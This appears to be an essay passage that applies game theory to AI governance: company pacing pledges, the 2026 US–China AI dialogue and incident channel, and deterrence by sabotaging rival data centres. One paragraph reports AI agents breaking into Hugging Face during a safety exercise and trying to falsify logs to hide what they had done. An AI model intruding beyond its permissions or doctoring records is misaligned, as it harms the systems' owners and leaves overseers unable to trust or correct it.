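On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

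Altman's answer is a small example of reciprocity, since one company's offer drew the same offer from another. But the companies matched each other on evaluators, who observe development without slowing it. Slowing down depended on coordination that the companies had not arranged. Evaluators would shorten the time that a company could hide a breach, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the companies would first have to agree on what speed counts as a breach. Until then, a company that speeds up gives its rivals reason to complain but breaks no promise to them.

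### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. They also agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

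United Daily News reported that the governments had promised another exchange by November and set it for the 27th. Bessent expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet linked to Chinese state television, set out more demanding aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

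Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, the US and Chinese governments would each need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers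 few results*, 2026).

### Why there is little to defect from

Reciprocity can sustain a promise to report incidents fairly easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has one serious incident per round. A country loses 1 point in embarrassment and lost secrecy by reporting its incident, and gains 3 from receiving the other side's report. Each gets 2 if both report and 0 if neither does, while a country that stays silent when the other reports gets 3. Grim trigger sustains reporting if δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.9, even a one in 18 chance per round of discovering a concealed incident is enough.

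The channel can't enforce anything much larger because each country would lose only 2 points per round if reporting ended, a loss worth 18 points today at δ = 0.9. Losing its rival's incident reports would not deter a government that expected to gain more than that from a secret AI project. The dialogue places no limit on such a project anyway, so a government could start one and still attend every meeting.

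The channel could still prevent a feud that begins with a mistake. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might think that Washington had ordered an attack. A quick explanation would let each side learn what the other thought it had seen. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, learning this protects friendly players from permanent conflict. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Records might not show which was true, since the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify logs to hide what they had done.

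The understanding about military decisions does set a limit, but a breach would be hard to detect. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds has taken part in the decision, and an outsider couldn't tell how much thought the officer gave it. Both militaries would also gain the most from faster decisions during a war, when neither would expect much from future cooperation.

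Gilad Abiri, in a commentary for Caixin, suggests that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on such a duty would give each side a specific commitment to keep or break. Kyle Chan considers a more ambitious step, an AI arms control treaty, very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

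For now, the two countries practise reciprocity more visibly over the materials and equipment for AI. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later in November. Each side can quickly withhold something the other wants. But the American threat weakens as China relies more on its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence.

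### Threatening to disable a rival's project

If a defection might be decisive, joining the race in response could be dangerous and come too late. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the threat of sabotage as a deterrent instead. They argued that a state that tried to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

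Sabotage is meant to prevent a defector from winning, so it could work where later punishment would not. In the earlier illustration, a decisive defection is worth 100 points to Ann, cooperation 30 and an unsuccessful defection 14. If she has a 50 percent chance of winning without interference, defection is worth 57 points to her on average. Ben can deter her if he has at least about a 63 percent chance of stopping her project in time.

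Hidden sites weaken the threat to disable a rival's data centres. Suppose Ben can disable any data centre he knows about, but there is a 40 percent chance that Ann is using one he doesn't know about. Her chance of winning is then 20 percent, which makes defection worth 31.2 points, so she defects. The threat would be weakest against a small programme running in ordinary commercial data centres.

Ben must also be willing to risk a war. If he would lose 100 points from Ann's victory and 500 from a war, sabotage that cuts her chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent is worth 30 points to him. He should therefore attack only if doing so raises the chance of war by less than 6 percentage points. When he is only one-fifth sure that a suspicious building houses a secret project, that limit falls to 1.2 percentage points. He could wait for better evidence, but Ann might finish the project first. He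 could also destroy a harmless laboratory by mistake and convince Ann that she needs a secret one, as Israel's attack on Osirak helped to convince Iraq.

Attribution is also difficult because large training runs can fail without sabotage. Suppose 10 percent of Ann's runs fail by accident, Ben sabotages 5 percent, and sabotage always succeeds. After a failure, Ann should put the chance that Ben was responsible at about one in three. If she retaliates and he was innocent, he will see an unprovoked attack. Ben could reduce this uncertainty by announcing his sabotage, but then Ann's government would face more pressure to respond. If he kept it secret, she might never learn that she had crossed a line.

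Sabotage could supplement an agreement if both governments first agreed on what would justify it. The chip declarations required by the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make it clearer when a project had broken the rules. But they would also show a rival where to strike, so undeclared chips would be safer from attack than declared ones.
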